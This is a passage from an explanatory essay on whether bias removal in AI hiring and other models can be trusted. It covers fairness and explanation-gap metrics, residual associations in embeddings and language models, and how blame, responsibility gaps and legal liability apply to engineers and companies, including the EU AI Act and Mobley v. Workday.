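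Domain-independent training reduced the figure to 12.6, the best result on COCO, but this version of the method requires the true gender of each person in the test pictures. Three other ways of choosing the answer don't use that information, and with them the figure was between 31 and 60. A company sorting photographs of strangers would have to use one of those three.

Dora Zhao and colleagues conclude that balancing datasets is futile when there are many attributes. In this test, COCO has 51 objects besides "person", which appears in every picture. They form 1,275 possible pairs and 20,825 triples, most of which will appear in few pictures or none. "Futile" seems too strong given the imSitu result, but engineers clearly can't balance everything, so they have to choose the combinations that matter for the people using the system.

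### Explanations that work better for one group

Yuying Zhao and colleagues looked for residual bias in the explanations of a model's decisions. They argue that a model can accept equal shares of two groups and still be unfair if its decisions are easier to explain for one of them.

Their measure of an explanation's quality is fidelity, by which they mean something different from Balagopalan and colleagues, who compared an imitation with the real model. Here, an explanation method names the feature that mattered most to a decision, and the researchers hide that feature and run the model again. The explanation scores 1 if a correct prediction becomes wrong, 0 if nothing changes, and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes correct. They then rank everyone's explanations and treat the top K% as high quality. The two gaps are:

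ratio-based gap = |share of women with a high-quality explanation − share of men with one|

value-based gap = |average quality of the women's high-quality explanations − average quality of the men's|.

Suppose the hiring company tests 100 men and 100 women with K set to 20, so that 40 explanations count as high quality. 20 of the men's explanations and 9 of the women's score 1, and the others score 0. The top 40 must therefore include 11 explanations that score 0. If 5 of these belong to men and 6 to women, the ratio-based gap is 25% − 15% = 10 points, and the value-based gap is 20/25 − 9/15 = 20 points. If all 11 belong to women, the ratio-based gap is zero and the value-based gap is 55 points. The published formulas have no rule for breaking ties, which matters a lot when most explanations have the same score.

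### The Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm

Yuying Zhao and colleagues also designed a training method to reduce unfairness in decisions and explanations together. It uses a neural network with an encoder, which turns a person's record into an internal list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that list into a decision. Each round of training goes like this:

1. The network encodes everyone's record and makes its predictions.
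2. An explanation method finds the most important feature for each person.
3. The program hides that feature and encodes the record again.
4. Among people with the same label, it measures how far apart the two groups' internal numbers are, once for the full records and once for the records with a feature hidden.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors and both distances.

In symbols, the network minimises

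prediction error + λ × [D(full records) + D(records with the top feature hidden)],

where D is the distance between the groups and λ sets how much fairness counts. If the groups look alike to the classifier before and after hiding the feature, it should treat them alike in both cases. Hiding the feature should then do about as much damage to the predictions for women as for men.

They compared this algorithm with an ordinary neural network and two existing remedies. "Reduction" turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. "Reweight" is Jiang and Nachum's method, which adjusts the weights of records during training and differs from the simple weight formula used earlier for the hiring records. These are the results on 1,000 German bank customers, with gaps between men and women in percentage points:

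| | Ordinary network | Reduction | Reweight | Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | 39.8 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 31.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Ratio-based explanation gap | 4.5 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Value-based explanation gap | 8.9 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 12.9 |

Reweighting roughly halved the parity gap, from 39.8 to 20.5, but the reweighted network's value-based explanation gap was 16.7, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary network. Reweighting seems to have moved bias from the decisions to the explanations.

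The evidence for that is weak. The 8.9 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 9.0, so single runs of the ordinary network could easily have had a gap as large as 16.7. The figure for reweighting has a standard deviation of zero only because that method gave the same result every time. Reduction and Reweight also used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, and there was no ordinary logistic regression to compare them with, so some of the difference in explanations may come from changing the model rather than from reweighting.

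The results were mixed on the other three datasets. Reweighting had a larger value-based gap than the ordinary network when predicting reoffending (3.2 against 2.1) and Portuguese grades (7.7 against 4.4), but a smaller one when predicting maths grades (3.6 against 4.2). Its ratio-based gap was smaller on two of these datasets and the same on the third.

The new algorithm had wider explanation gaps on the German data than the ordinary network, although it was designed partly to narrow them. It still had the highest overall score on this and the other datasets. That score is the average of three accuracy measures, minus the average of the two decision gaps, minus the average of the two explanation gaps. On the German data, the algorithm scored 28.6 points higher than the ordinary network. Smaller decision gaps added 29.7 points and better accuracy added 3.6, while larger explanation gaps subtracted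 4.8. The algorithm seems good at making decisions fairer, but its benefits for explanations are less certain.

### Is a gap in explanations unfair?

Differences in explanation quality between groups can be harmful if people rely on the explanations. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who uses explanations to decide whether to trust a model. If the explanations are less accurate for one group of patients, the doctor may make worse decisions about that group. But the paper doesn't treat every difference as harmful. A model may need more information to make a good prediction for some groups, and forcing all explanations to be equally short could make them less accurate.

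A difference between groups may also come from the explanation method. Balagopalan and colleagues explained the same income model with two different imitations of it. A decision tree's accuracy in copying the model differed by 4.5 points between groups. The difference was 0.3 points for an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. The income model was a logistic regression, which also adds up separate effects, so the additive imitation suited it almost perfectly.

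Another weakness of the fidelity score is that it depends on how close people are to the cut-off. Suppose the hiring company accepts able applicants who score above 40%, and hiding an applicant's main qualification always lowers the score by 20 points. An able man with a score of 70% falls to 50%, so the prediction stays correct and his explanation scores 0. An able woman with a score of 45% falls to 25%, so the prediction becomes wrong and her explanation scores 1. The method named the right feature for both. If able women usually score closer to the cut-off, they will seem to get better explanations without being better off.

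Yuying Zhao and colleagues chose to measure the quality of explanations because comparing the explanations themselves requires deciding which differences in reasoning are acceptable. That decision takes knowledge of the field, and people may disagree about it. Several papers from 2026 compare the explanations anyway.

### The same decision for different reasons

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard say a model has procedural bias when it uses different reasoning for different groups solely because of a protected attribute. The lender's model in their earlier example has this bias because it penalised one of two similar applicants more heavily for debt, even though it approved both.

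To find out how often fair decisions and fair reasoning go together, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, trained 140 models, using seven methods on four datasets. They explained each decision with integrated gradients, which compares a person's record x with a reference record b. The score for feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average rate at which the model's output changes with feature j between b and x).

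One study explained every decision twice, once with the average man as the reference and once with the average woman, using only people with the same true label. It counted any difference in the features' relative importance between the two explanations as a disparity in reasoning.

The gap in error rates between groups explained only 5.9% of the variation in the disparity in reasoning. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, five of the seven methods had the same gap in error rates, 0.023, but their disparities in reasoning ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. FairX, the paper's own method, had the lowest disparity, but it had an advantage on this test because it penalises this disparity during training.

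It's also doubtful that the measure detects different reasoning. Suppose the hiring company gives every applicant two points per year of experience and one point per mark on a test. An applicant has 10 years of experience and 14 marks. The average hired man has 8 years and 10 marks, and the average hired woman has 6 years and 10 marks.

| Reference | Points from experience | Points from test | Share from experience |
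|---|---|---|---|
| Average hired man | 2 × (10 − 8) = 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 50% |
| Average hired woman | 2 × (10 − 6) = 8 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 67% |

The explanations differ because men and women differ in average experience, even though the company applies one formula to everybody. The measure may be useful for finding proxies, but this difference isn't evidence that the model applies different rules to women.

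Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, warn about a very similar mistake. They compare an applicant who earns $60,000, from a group with an average income of $50,000, with one who earns $62,000, from a group with an average of $55,000. Measured against their own groups' averages, the applicants are $10,000 and $7,000 above the reference, so income seems to matter less for the richer applicant. If the reference is $50,000 for both, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it, and the $2,000 gap is the real difference in their incomes.

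Their improved test matches each applicant with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label, and explains both decisions from the same reference. They report substantial hidden bias in models with fair outcomes, using credit, income and mortgage data. Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant. The researchers leave out postcodes, for example, because postcodes are linked to race.

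*GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) tests the stability of explanations by making small changes to people's records and measuring how much the average of their SHAP and LIME explanations changed. On the German credit data, a model reweighted with a different method from Jiang and Nachum's tied for the smallest gap in stability between groups, 0.01, although it had the largest statistical parity gap of the four models. So reweighting looks bad for explanations on one measure and good on another.

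The results also depended on the explanation method. Popoola and Sheppard tested whether stability differed between racial groups in data on reoffending. For a neural network, the p-value was 0.25 with SHAP, 0.008 with LIME and 0.002 with the average of the two. (A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.) For the reweighted model, only LIME found a significant difference. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to combine several methods, and it also gives reason to doubt that any one of these gaps comes from the model alone.

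Most of this work comes from the same two researchers, but their survey describes some independent support. Wang, Huang and Yao tested eight datasets with another measure and found models with every combination of fair or unfair decisions and fair or unfair reasoning. Fair decisions therefore don't seem to guarantee consistent reasoning. It is much less certain how often a model has one without the other, because the answer changes with the measure.

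### Associations that survive in language

Language researchers learned early that a correction can pass its own test and still leave most of the bias in place. Before today's large language models, many programs used word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers and put words with similar uses close together. "Nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he". One popular remedy resembled Karvonen and Marks's edit, but set every word's position along a gender direction to zero instead of to a midpoint. The remedy will therefore always pass a test that measures only positions along that direction.

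In a different test, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. A program then sorted the corrected words into two clusters without using their original leanings. The clusters matched those leanings for 92.5% of the words. For another method, applied while the embeddings were being trained, the figure was 85.6%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had leaned towards women.

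Modern language models change a word's representation with its context, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The lesson still applies to newer edits. Karvonen and Marks were right to judge their edits by interview decisions, since the edits would have been certain to pass a test along the direction they changed.

Bai and colleagues (2025) found a newer version of the problem, described in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers had trained them to avoid expressing prejudice. Such models can do well on tests that ask about stereotypes openly. Bai and colleagues instead adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations. A prompt might give the model two names, Julia and Ben, and ask it to put one of them next to each word in a list about home and work.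 The score is

(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1.

If the model gives Julia seven home words and one work word, and gives Ben one home word and seven work words, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. A score of zero means no association. The models showed stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health.

When a model has to assign every word to Julia or Ben, its answers may only show that it has learned the stereotype. Bai and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second test, in which the models made decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. The word associations helped predict such decisions. The situations were invented, though, and a model may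 behave differently when it judges one application at a time instead of choosing between two people.

Companies have since replaced the models in that study. The hiring audits of newer models found mostly small gaps, often in favour of women and Black applicants, so we can't assume that the old associations still lead to the same decisions. But a model that makes fair interview decisions may still have those associations.

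Testing one model by itself may also miss bias in a system that uses several. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that discuss how urgently patients need care. With the model Qwen3, the racial disparity was larger after the agents combined their judgments than before they began, in all three of these arrangements:

| How the agents worked together | Before discussion | Combined decision | Combined decision after telling each agent to correct its own bias |
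|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Decentralised | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| Layers | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.083 |

The paper concludes that asking agents to correct themselves makes the disparity worse. It did in two rows here, but it reduced the disparity in the decentralised team. Each figure comes from 120 cases run three times, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, the disparity grew most in the layered team, whose agents had the smallest disparity to begin with, so someone who tested only the individual agents would have picked the wrong team as the safest.

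A claim to have "debiased" a model may also cover only a few kinds of bias. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity, 39 with age and 25 with nationality. In 155 of the papers, the researchers gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. Only 20 papers included recommendations for using the results in real systems. Ghosh and Wilson note that some biases persist in common products even though researchers have published successful remedies for them.

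### Tests to run before calling bias removed

The hiring company's engineers could work through the following list, after deciding how large a gap they would accept:

- Measure both fairness gaps on records that played no part in the mitigation, and report the margin of error. If the 200 reassessed applications came from 120 men and 80 women, and the model accepted 40% of each, the parity gap would be zero with a margin of about 14 points either way. The equal opportunity gap also needs trustworthy labels, such as the results of the trial hires.
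- Check combinations of features, such as women with a career break and no degree. Count the people in each combination, and compare the model's result with what a perfect model would score on the same people.
- Use at least one measure that the mitigation did not try to improve. If the engineers trained the model to close the parity gap, a small parity gap is weak evidence that it is fair.
- Look for the protected attribute in places where the correction was supposed to remove it. Engineers can see whether a new classifier can recover sex from the model's internal numbers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a similar audit, in which a classifier tries to tell groups apart from the explanations alone. If it succeeds, the engineers should find out which features gave the groups away, since men and women may also differ in ways that are relevant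 to the job.
- Match men and women who have the same relevant qualifications, and compare the reasons for their scores as well as the decisions. Use the same reference record for both people and more than one explanation method.
- For a language model, ask it to choose between two candidates as well as to judge each one separately, and use the job adverts and company descriptions that recruiters will really give it.
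- Test the whole system, including any other models and the recruiters who make the final decision.
- Repeat the tests for age, disability, religion and other attributes that the mitigation did not target.
- Run them all again when the applicants, the adverts or the model change.

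## Deciding who is to blame

Testing can show that a hiring model still disadvantages women, but not whether its engineers did anything wrong. That depends on what they could have done and what they knew, or should have known.

*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) describes the two conditions that philosophers usually require before blaming someone. The control condition is that the person did the action, caused the result, or had enough control over it. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Someone who meets both conditions can be blamed and perhaps punished.

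### Four engineers

Suppose that four engineers worked for four versions of the hiring company, and that each built a model that turned away able women.

- Anna had better data and ignored it. New assessors had judged 200 old applications, and a colleague told her that they had accepted far more women than the recruiters had. Using their decisions would have delayed the launch by two weeks, so she trained the model on the recruiters' decisions.
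- Ben never checked. He used the recruiters' decisions too, and reported the model's overall accuracy. His records included each applicant's sex, so he could have calculated the statistical parity gap in a few minutes, but it didn't occur to him.
- Carla had only the recruiters' decisions. She told her manager in writing that the model would probably underrate women, that she couldn't tell by how much, and that nobody should use it to reject applicants. The manager used it to reject applicants.
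- David did everything he could. He persuaded the company to hire some rejected applicants for a trial, chose cut-offs from the results, tested the model thoroughly and reported the gaps that remained. A year later, the company found that the model underrated women who had worked abroad. His test data had included only three of them.

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Could have used better labels | Knew about the risk |
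| Ben | Could have corrected the model or warned someone | Didn't know, but could easily have found out |
| Carla | None over the labels, some over how the company used the model | Knew, and told her manager |
| David | Little over the bias that remained | Knew that some might remain, but not where |

Anna meets both conditions. Ben seems to fail the knowledge condition, but most people would blame him too, so the condition can't simply be that the person knew.

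### Recklessness, negligence and culpable ignorance

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes recklessness from negligence, and Stinson applies the distinction to algorithmic bias. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, as Anna did, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about, as Ben was.

Both words depend on a judgement about what is reasonable. Two weeks is not long to spend on treating several hundred women fairly, so Anna's excuse is weak. If getting the better labels had taken a year and most of the company's budget, using the old ones might have been a reasonable risk, and in that case she would not have been reckless even though she knew about the risk.

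Ben's ignorance is culpable ignorance, which means he ought to have found out what he didn't know. In a well-known example from 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. Smith traces the blame back to the earlier failure that left him ignorant. Ben's earlier failure was to skip a calculation that takes a few minutes and that anyone who builds hiring software should know about.

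How much Ben should have found out depends on how easy it was, how serious the harm could be, and whether there were any warnings. David also didn't know about a problem, but he had looked for problems of that kind, and three people were too few to reveal it. Stinson's clearest case of negligence is Wu and Zhang's attempt to predict criminality from faces. She points out that they could easily have learned why nineteenth-century attempts to do this were objectionable, and that police and courts often discriminate.

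The standard also rises over time. In 2018, the manufacturer of the health algorithm could say that predicting costs was normal industry practice. A company that chose the same label today would be ignoring one of the best-known results in the field.

Some philosophers think that even Ben may not be to blame. Gideon Rosen has argued that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did earlier, knowing it was wrong, such as skipping a course he knew he needed. Perhaps Ben never did anything like that, and sincerely believed that he only had to check overall accuracy. Since it is hard to know what anyone was thinking, Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame.

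This would excuse too much. Someone who never thinks about other people's interests will knowingly do wrong less often than someone who worries about them, and it would be odd if that made him less blameworthy. But Rosen's argument is a good reason to blame Ben less than Anna, and to ask who trained him. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, most engineers who received written advice on correcting a skewed sample did not follow it, so Ben might have needed more than a reminder.

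Luck also affects how harshly people judge Ben. If his company's recruiters had been fair, the same carelessness would probably have produced a harmless model. He would have been just as negligent, but there would have been no unfair rejections to blame him for.

### What a lack of better data excuses

Carla had no better labels, so she isn't to blame for the state of the data, because it makes no sense to blame her for failing to do the impossible. But she still controlled other things, and the lack of better data doesn't excuse her if she neglected them.

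Even with bad labels, she could test the model by calculating its statistical parity gap. She could also report that the equal opportunity gap was unknown and show how it would change under different assumptions.

She could disclose what she knew to someone able to act on it. In her note she named the group likely to suffer and the use to avoid, so her manager could have made a different decision. A sentence in an appendix saying that "all data may contain bias" would not have helped anyone decide. Telling the wrong person is not enough either. If a developer tells a researcher that a medical system uses biased data, this protects patients only if the doctors who rely on the system also hear about it.

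She could also look for a less discriminatory model that was equally accurate. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose that Carla set aside 200 of the old records, for 120 men and 80 women, and trained the model twice with different settings:

| | Agreement with the recruiters | Men accepted | Women accepted | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 64 of 120 (53%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 33 points |
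| Model 2 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 52 of 120 (43%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 8 points |

Both models accept 80 people and agree with the recruiters equally often. If Carla used Model 1 only because she trained it first, she would be accepting a much larger parity gap for no benefit. The smaller gap doesn't prove that Model 2 is fairer, because the women might really have been less able on average, but her only evidence of that is decisions she already distrusts. If she searches for a model that has a smaller gap and performs as well, and finds none, she has still done what she could.

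Finally, she could refuse to build the model or refuse to hand it over. It is harder to say whether she should, because that depends on what the company would do instead. Refusing might not help any of the women if the company would just go back to the same recruiters, but it could do a lot of good if the company would read the applications properly. The case for refusing is clearest when no possible dataset would make the purpose acceptable, as with Wu and Zhang's system.

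Engineers often reply that somebody else would build the system anyway. This may be true, and it affects how much good a refusal would do, but it doesn't make taking part harmless. The risk they would take by refusing also matters, and the head of a department can usually refuse more safely than a freelancer who needs the money.

How much Carla is to blame depends on what she expected her manager to do. If he had promised to use the model only to find extra people to interview and then broke his promise, he is to blame for the rejections. If he had told her from the start that he would ignore her warning, she knowingly supplied a tool for a use she thought unfair, and the note doesn't fully excuse her.

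### Whether anyone meets the conditions

So far it has been possible to find someone who could have acted differently. But Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, a problem now known as the responsibility gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his reasoning. Responsibility requires control and foresight, but when a machine keeps learning and adapting to new situations, its makers and users can neither fully control nor predict what it does.

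Lin and Chen add that engineers often can't explain how a model reaches its decisions, even if they built it. They conclude that designers of AI systems have some difficulty meeting either condition, though they don't think we should stop holding individuals responsible.

The argument from opacity is weaker than it looks in cases of biased hiring, because engineers can know that a model rejects women without knowing why. Ben could have counted the rejections without understanding any of the calculation. Many hiring models also stop learning once their engineers have finished training them, so the company uses the same model that the engineers tested.

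The kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found in language models is a better candidate for a gap. In their tests, warnings against bias worked when the prompts were simple, but the bias returned when the prompts included realistic details, such as an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The company that trained a model can't foresee every employer's prompt, and the employer knows little about the training. But the employer could test its own prompt with pairs of matching applications, as Karvonen and Marks did, and if it never tried, it is in much the same position as Ben.

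David's case does contain a gap, since the model harmed some women and nobody was at fault. This isn't very puzzling, because people can cause accidents without being to blame for them. But somebody still has to correct the model and reconsider the women it turned away. Lima and colleagues describe a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, made for military robots, that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. They compare this to some carmakers' promises to take responsibility for accidents their self-driving cars cause. The hiring company could likewise name a director who accepts a duty to put right any unfairness that comes to light, whoever caused it. Accepting this duty would not mean she had done anything wrong.

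### How explanations can move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a decision, such as those from LIME, can widen the gap, though one might expect them to close it by showing which choice led to an unfair decision and who made it. Their argument has three parts.

The first is that an explanation can make the program itself look blameworthy. They start from T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind that person's behaviour. A program that lists the reasons for its decisions can look as if it acts on reasons, so people may blame the program and overlook the company that made it.

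The second is that explanations can shift responsibility onto the people the system judges. Suppose the hiring company tells a rejected applicant that she would have scored 20 points higher without her career break. This sounds like useful advice and suggests that the result was partly up to her, even though she can't undo the break and had no say in whether the model should count it against her.

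The third is that designers choose what the explanations show. A company could use this control to scapegoat either the program or the applicant. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer systems that people can understand directly, and want binding regulation so that designers can't escape responsibility.

The evidence for the first part is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but people blame AI systems whether or not the systems explain themselves. To show that explanations increase this blame, researchers would have to compare how much people blame a system for an unfair decision with and without an explanation.

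Inside a company, explanations can also make it harder to avoid blame. If Ben had run SHAP and seen that career breaks were lowering the scores of many women, he could not have claimed ignorance. If he then did nothing, he would have been reckless instead of negligent. A company that wanted to protect itself might prefer its engineers not to look, which is a reason not to accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

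### Many hands

Engineers are rarely the only people involved. When many people contribute to a computer system, it is hard to say who should answer for its failures. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in the 1990s, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to it. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because engineers often assemble a system from datasets, models and software that other organisations made.

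At the hiring company, the recruiters made the original decisions. A manager chose the purpose and the deadline, and perhaps rewarded only accuracy. A supplier may have provided the software that reads CVs. Ben trained the model, and the personnel department decided to send a rejection email to everyone below the cut-off.

Each of them may be fully to blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. Suppose Ben, his manager and the head of personnel could each have discovered the gap, and the company would have stopped using the model if any one of them had. Each could then have prevented the harm by looking, and that remains true even though the other two could have prevented it as well. Compensation, however, does have to be divided. If the company owes the rejected women $300,000, they should receive it once, and someone has to work out who pays what.

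Some steps need several people. Ben could design a trial of rejected applicants, but only the manager could offer them jobs. If Ben proposed the trial and the manager refused, Ben did his part. If Ben never mentioned it, he can't defend himself by guessing that the manager would have refused. We also can't reasonably blame the manager for turning down an idea that nobody raised.

The manager may deserve more blame than Ben or Carla, because managers usually control the model's purpose, budget and final use. But a manager who asked Ben whether the model was fair and got a confident but wrong answer has a reasonable excuse. Knowledge and control often belong to different people, who then have a duty to share them with each other.

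### Responsibility without blame

Sometimes an injustice persists although nobody in particular did anything wrong. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called this structural injustice. Her example, which Lin and Chen retell, is a woman called Sandy. Rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs a home that is near her job and suitable for her children. Each of these facts may be unobjectionable, but together they leave her homeless, even though no landlord mistreats her and no policy discriminates against her.

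Lin and Chen argue that AI bias is often like this. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. AI developers need large datasets, so they tend to work on problems for which data already exist. A team that builds a tool for cystic fibrosis does nothing wrong, but if every team chooses its problems this way, the patients who already get more research will get better tools as well. Stinson similarly argues that the lack of Black and female faces in common face recognition datasets has systemic causes, such as who gets to work in computer science, and she doesn't think individual researchers are necessarily at fault.

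Young therefore proposed a second kind of responsibility, based on a person's connection to an unjust structure. It differs from blame in several ways:

| | Blame | Young's shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Looks towards | What someone did | What people should change |
| Requires | Control and knowledge | Taking part in the structure |
| Applies to | Particular wrongdoers | Nearly everyone involved |
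| Met by | Accepting blame, punishment or a duty to compensate | Joining with others to reform the structure |

On this view, engineers, chief executives, governments and ordinary users all share responsibility for biased AI, but their responsibilities differ. Young suggested that people consider their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act as a group. The hiring company's directors have the power to change how it recruits. The men who got jobs have benefited from the current process and can support changes to it. The rejected women have the strongest interest in reform, and know things about the process that the engineers don't. A professional association of engineers could refuse to accept overall accuracy as a sufficient test, which would be difficult for Ben alone.

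Lin and Chen mention several critics of Young's proposal. Martha Nussbaum doubted that such a responsibility could be separated from blame. If people have a duty to help reform a structure and ignore it for years, it seems right to blame them eventually. Anne Schwenkenbecher criticised the idea of shared responsibility as too vague. If nearly everyone is responsible, each person can easily wait for the others to act.

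Young meant her model to add to ordinary blame, not replace it, and using it to excuse Anna and Ben would be a mistake. They did particular things wrong, and other people's share in an unjust society doesn't change that. The model is more useful for David, and for Carla if her manager deceived her. Neither deserves blame, but both know more than most people about how the company's hiring goes wrong, which gives them a reason to help change it.

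### Blame when people disagree about fairness

All of this assumes that the model's results were unfair, and someone might deny that. The charge of bias often rests on the egalitarian idea that groups should do equally well, or at least have equal chances, which not everybody accepts. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *Forbidden Grounds* (1992) that private employers in competitive markets should be free to hire whomever they like, for any reason. On his view, even an employer who openly preferred men would not wrong women in a way the law should correct. A less radical critic might say that employers should judge each applicant on merit and ignore how the groups compare.

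The objection has some force against charges that rely only on the statistical parity gap. If just 100 of the company's 400 female applicants could do the job and it hired all of them, someone who believes in hiring on merit would see nothing unfair in the 25-point gap. Someone who believes in equal outcomes might still object, perhaps because women had fewer chances to learn the skills for the job. They can't settle this disagreement by inspecting the data.

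But many charges of bias don't depend on a controversial view about equality. If the model rejects women who would do the job better than the men it accepts, it fails by the standard of merit, and the company loses good employees. People on either side of the debate about equality can also criticize Ben, since he didn't know enough about his model to say whether it met any standard of fairness.

The disagreement matters more for an engineer like David. Suppose he chose equal opportunity as his measure, explained why, and closed the gap it measured. A critic who prefers statistical parity may think he chose wrongly, but blaming him for taking a reasonable position in an unresolved dispute would be harsh. Blaming an engineer who tried six measures and reported only the one that made the model look good would be fairer.

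Governments disagree about this too. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The order didn't repeal the laws, and applicants can still sue.

### Why liability and blame come apart

Someone can be legally liable, and so have to pay or comply, without being morally to blame, or the reverse. To claim disparate impact under American employment law, an applicant must show a significant disadvantage for a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disadvantage. The applicant doesn't have to prove what anyone knew or intended. An employer can usually defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective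 alternative that discriminates less. David's company could therefore be liable even though David is blameless, and Carla's search for a second model would make legal as well as moral sense.

A claim of intentional discrimination is much harder to prove. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California repeated the rule that such a claim requires more than an employer's awareness that a policy harms a group. Anna knew that her model would probably harm women, but she wanted to save two weeks, not to exclude them. Her company might therefore escape such a claim, even though she is the most blameworthy of the four.

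Legal liability also falls mostly on organisations. According to the same ruling, a federal appeals court held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination at work. One reason was that an employer who has to pay damages will soon correct its staff. An employed engineer would presumably have the same protection. So whether an engineer is to blame may have a clear moral answer but hardly matter in court.

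### What the EU's AI Act asks of training data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules in advance for how companies handle their data, rather than relying on someone to prove harm afterwards. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications. As adopted, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This wording allows for imperfect data, so a company in Carla's position doesn't break the rule just because its records have faults it could not remove.

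However, accurate records of unfair decisions contain no errors in the ordinary sense. Article 10 deals with this separately by requiring companies to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. Ben's failure to check would breach these duties, even if he could not have obtained better labels. The duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops the system and sells it or uses it under its own name, not on Ben personally.

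None of this applies to hiring systems yet. The EU postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its December 2027 deadline falls under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A supplier could therefore release a biased hiring system in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and avoid Article 10 for years. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

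None of the eight changes that Orrick describes alters the standard for data quality, but one weakens a common excuse. Engineers sometimes say that privacy law prevents them from learning which group people belong to. The new Article 4a, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* reproduces, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. Orrick says that the amendments extend this permission beyond high-risk systems, with safeguards such as access controls and timely deletion, but create no new duty to look for bias. Checking may therefore now be easier for a small company outside the high-risk category.

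### A software supplier in court

A closely watched American lawsuit over biased hiring software is against a supplier rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, which sells personnel software. Every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging among other things that its screening tools had learned from biased training data. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

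Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the anti-discrimination laws cover employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument at an early stage of the case. The laws also cover an employer's "agent", and she ruled that a supplier can be one if employers hand over to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, she said, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet would not be liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

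The judge tested Workday's position by imagining a supplier who sells employers a tool, knowing but not telling them that it screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier could not be liable either, no one would be. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and the judge thought the laws included the word "agent" to close it.

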